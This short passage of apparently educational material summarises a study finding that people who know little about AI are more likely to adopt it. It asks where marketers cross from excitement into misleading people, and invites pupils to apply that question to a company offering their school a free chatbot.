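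Tully and colleagues conclude that companies may benefit from aiming AI products at people who know little about AI and promoting an "aura of magic", though they warn against exploiting such customers. The American Marketing Association's summary of the study for teachers, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), includes the question of where marketers should draw the line between creating excitement and misleading people. Pupils could ask the same question of a company that offers their school a free chatbot, especially if the company also offers to teach them about AI.
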